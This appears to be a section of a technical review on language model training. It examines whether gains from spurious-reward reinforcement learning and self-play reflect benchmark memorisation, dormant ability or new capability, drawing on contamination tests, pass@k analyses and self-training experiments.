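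### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. To check, they gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often each model reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the results in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
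| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It could hardly have worked out so many answers from the part of each problem it was shown, and it failed on the newer tests, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Training on these problems with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse quickly.

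Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became easier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B to predict, but the full text of questions and answers became harder. For Llama and OLMo, both became harder to predict. They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one and traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers.

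The method assumes part of the conclusion, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also result from real learning. The comparison with LiveMathBench is more convincing. Scores there rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Since the correctness of the rewards made no difference, the model had probably learned a better format or begun to use ability it already had.

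Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. This matters because many self-play papers use Qwen3 models and test them on MATH-500. A model can get better at recalling mathematics problems even if it never trains on them during self-play. This objection applies less to SPIRAL's gain on Octothinker, which is not a Qwen model.

### Dormant ability

Memorising test questions can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of the model, saved just before and just after its developers began adding more specialised data during its original training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards.

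| Source of the answers | Version in training | Score before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from the same training data, so the difference must come from the model. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference, because both versions trained on the same accidentally rewarded mistakes.

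In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Training on random text can't have taught the model arithmetic, so it must have made the model's existing ability easier to use.

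The highest scores are misleading on their own, because an average gain of 4.5 points alongside a best gain of 66.5 means that most runs gained little or got worse. This also makes the result easier to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards were unstable on new problems. A developer could not rely on such training, but a paper that reported only its best run could make it look very effective.

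*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the cause of these gains an open question because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. It also notes that most of the improvement from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025.

### More reliable or more capable

Even a real gain on new problems can mean two different things. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now solve more reliably what it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k. For one problem with a success rate of $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

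$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A 40 percent of the time and problem B 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 doubles from 22.5 to 45 percent, but its pass@64 falls from 98 to 50 percent. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but not for someone who can check 64.

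*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with RLVR outperformed their base models when allowed few attempts per problem but did worse when allowed many. This held across several model families, algorithms and subjects. The paper concludes that the training did not take models beyond what their base models could already do, whereas learning from a stronger teacher could. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports the conclusion about RLVR on a small scale. It identified 29 school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts, and 23.5 percent of its single attempts succeeded.

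Pass@k is a questionable measure of ability. At large $k$, some of a base model's successes may be lucky guesses reached through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that the pattern depends on the task and on model size. On AIME, its trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind the base model at large $k$, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead at every $k$ tested.

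The usual fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing, because an average can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable for the first time while others stopped being solvable. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256, while training on problems that the model already often solved could lower it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not.

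Self-Guided Self-Play provides better evidence of new ability, because self-play proved some Lean theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, and a Lean proof is much harder to guess than an AIME answer. The self-play run generated twice as many outputs, so extra compute could explain part of the result, although the run's higher fitted ceiling weakens this explanation.

### Absolute Zero under the same test

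*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) applied the pass@k test to Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models. Self-play improved results at small $k$, but the base models did better at large $k$. The drop at large $k$ was not statistically significant, and Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves a model's range better than ordinary RLVR. This is uncertain, because a non-significant drop may still be real, and their pass@k curves compare self-play only with the base models.

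Some researchers also argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gives no probability. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice, training can only reinforce solutions that the model samples. A proof with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt will probably never appear in a few million attempts, but if practice on easier problems raises its chance to one in a thousand, ordinary sampling can find it. The argument therefore doesn't show that a model trained on a long series of well-chosen problems will still be limited to the solutions it could find at the start.

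Other measurements showed how self-play changes a model:

- The proposer's questions became harder during training, and the solver wrote longer answers to harder questions. The base model adjusted its length much less.
- The model's outputs became less varied, as they do in ordinary RLVR. This happened more slowly in the 3-billion-parameter model when the proposer role received no training.
- In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 45.7 percent of the parameters stayed exactly the same. Self-play changed a larger share than RLVR and a smaller share than supervised fine-tuning.

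The last comparison used other developers' models, which may have been trained for longer or on different data. It also counted how many parameters changed without showing what the changes do, so it can't establish that self-play teaches a different kind of skill.

Chae and colleagues then gave the proposer R-Zero's reward, which is highest when half of the attempts succeed. Final accuracy fell by 2 percent. They still call the proposer the critical component, but the experiment shows only that this change to its reward didn't help. In the original Absolute Zero tests, training the proposer had brought little benefit.

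### What the second role adds

Plain self-training offers a more direct way to judge the value of a trained proposer. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), a model is given short topic labels such as "Abstract Algebra" and writes questions, each with an explanation and an answer. The model receives no reward for good questions, so proposer and solver do not compete, and the method is at most a borderline case of self-play.

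One copy of the model, the student, gets only the question and generates an answer. A second copy, the teacher, also gets the explanation and answer written earlier. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. The teacher is a moving average of the student's recent versions, so one bad batch doesn't change it much.

Two filters select the questions. The first keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, both for the original question and for a rewording. The second discards questions that the student always answers in the expected way. Neither filter checks against a known correct answer, so a mistake that the model makes consistently can pass both.

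The table gives average scores, in percent, for two small Gemma 4 models from Google. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before answering. All of the first three trained versions in the table except R-Zero used the same self-made data. R-Zero trained its own proposer.

| Training | E2B | E2B, thinking | E4B | E4B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 71.3 |
| Imitating the self-made answers | 40.0 | 60.3 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
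| GRPO, rewarding agreement with those answers | 39.3 | 60.1 | 47.3 | 71.3 |
| On-policy self-training | 45.6 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| R-Zero | 41.8 | 61.6 | 47.0 | 72.9 |

R-Zero and the GRPO version both use reinforcement learning, but only R-Zero trains its proposer. R-Zero scored 2.5, 1.5 and 1.6 points higher in three cases and 0.3 points lower in the fourth. These differences are a rough estimate of what the trained proposer adds, because the questions and filters also differed and Sick and colleagues used their own version of R-Zero. Changing how the model learned from its questions made a larger difference. On identical data, on-policy self-training scored 2.9 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO.

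Existing ability explains part of these gains too. In the paper's most prominent result, E2B's score without thinking on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 37.5 to 47.7 percent. Before training, the model already scored 69.9 percent with thinking, and training raised that by only 1.2 points. The 8.2-point gain on school mathematics with thinking is harder to explain by existing ability.

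E2B also improved on MMLU when the self-made answers carried no useful information. It gained 3.1 points when the teacher saw no explanation or answer, 2.7 when the teacher saw material from a different problem, and 3.3 when both filters were off and 75 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. About a third of the full gain therefore seems to come from the training procedure.

E2B's score on MATH-500 fell by 4.9 points after the model trained with this method on three groups of topics together. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only strengthen knowledge the model already has.

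### When a closed loop can improve

A model learns nothing from training on a random sample of its own answers, because perfect imitation would only reproduce its existing probabilities. For the model to improve, the training has to favour good answers over bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024) studies how much a model's answers improve when it selects among them using its own checks.

A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. As in the analysis of Zhou's judges, $a$ is the model's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the check accepts. Training on the accepted answers can raise accuracy by about

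$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a \;=\; \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}.$$

If 60 percent of the answers are correct, and the check accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 69 percent, a gain of 9 points. If the check accepts both kinds equally often, $t - f$ is zero and so is the gain, however good the model is at solving problems. If the check accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, training makes the model worse.

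*Mind the Gap* found that such gains were small and uneven on school mathematics. With a simple multiple-choice check, its scaled measure of the gain was 7.46 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model and −6.09 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the measure ranged from −0.01 percent for the smallest model to 2.47 percent for the largest.

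A Python interpreter or a proof checker accepts nearly all correct answers and hardly any wrong ones, so the loop can improve as long as the model sometimes succeeds. If the model never succeeds, $a$ is zero and even a perfect check has no correct answers to select. The strongest theoretical reason for having a second role is that a proposer can write an easier problem for which $a$ is above zero.

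A self-play loop can also take in outside information, as SPICE does by drawing questions and answers from documents. Whether a loop needs this depends on the subject. Mao and colleagues point out that a well-posed mathematics problem already determines its answer, so the model lacks only the ability to work it out. Practice can build that ability, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go. But a model can't learn from practice alone who won an election held after its training text ended.

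*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that self-play stalls when new data stop adding information that a model of limited capacity can learn. Puzzles that the solver has mastered or that are too complex for it to understand add nothing. The paper lists three requirements for continued progress: roles that improve together but have different abilities, a model whose capacity grows, and an active search for outside information. The self-play experiments described so far used models of fixed size, so they don't test the requirement that capacity grow.

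*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a proposal for future research, but it includes small experiments on two ways for people to supply information. In the first experiment, models wrote 1,000 questions each, and the Vendi score estimated how many distinct kinds of question there were. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompting with an existing dataset raised the highest score to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the 175 human examples used for reference. More varied questions may help training, but the experiment did not test this.

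The second experiment tested judges on pairs of answers in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. An explicit list of criteria raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 84 percent. All nine judges improved, although the test had only 50 examples of each kind. In the formula, better criteria increase the difference between $t$ and $f$.

Yu and colleagues also found that a self-training loop ran out of useful data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 percent by the third round, and a smaller version's rose from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores. The models trained on answers they had labelled themselves, without a trained proposer, so the result doesn't show that every form of self-play levels off this early.

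### Evidence from large laboratories

Published research from large AI companies does not establish how they train their commercial models. In a paper from Google and Ulm University, Sick and colleagues experimented with two small Gemma models and did not claim that Google trains its Gemini products this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses a fixed problem-writer, is a specialised system, not a general language model.

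DeepSeek's account of DeepSeek-R1 is more direct, because it describes the training of a released model. That model learned to reason well without self-play, though self-play might have improved it further. The controlled comparisons mostly use small models, and the AIME result for the 32-billion-parameter model is a reason to expect some conclusions to change with model size.
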